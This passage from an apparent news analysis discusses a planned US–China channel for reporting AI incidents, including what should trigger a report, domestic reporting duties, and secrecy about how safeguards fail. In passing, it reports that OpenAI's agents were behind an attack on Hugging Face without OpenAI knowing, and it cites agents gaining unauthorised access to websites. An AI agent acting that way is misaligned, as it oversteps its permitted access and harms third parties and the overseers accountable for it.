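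The two governments first need to decide which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover many of the incidents of 2026, while Chan's would probably exclude all of them. A high threshold would prevent an excess of minor warnings, but it would also give the governments little practice using the channel before a crisis.

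Triolo also says both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the US, such reporting is still voluntary at the federal level. On 13 July, US officials could not have warned China that OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI itself didn't know.

Rivalry over copying could make the channel harder to use. A useful warning may reveal what a model can do or how its safeguards failed, and each side wants to keep that information from the other. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two countries protect such details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts the relationship can support much more than the two governments agreed to in September, but thinks talking could still help each side understand the risks.
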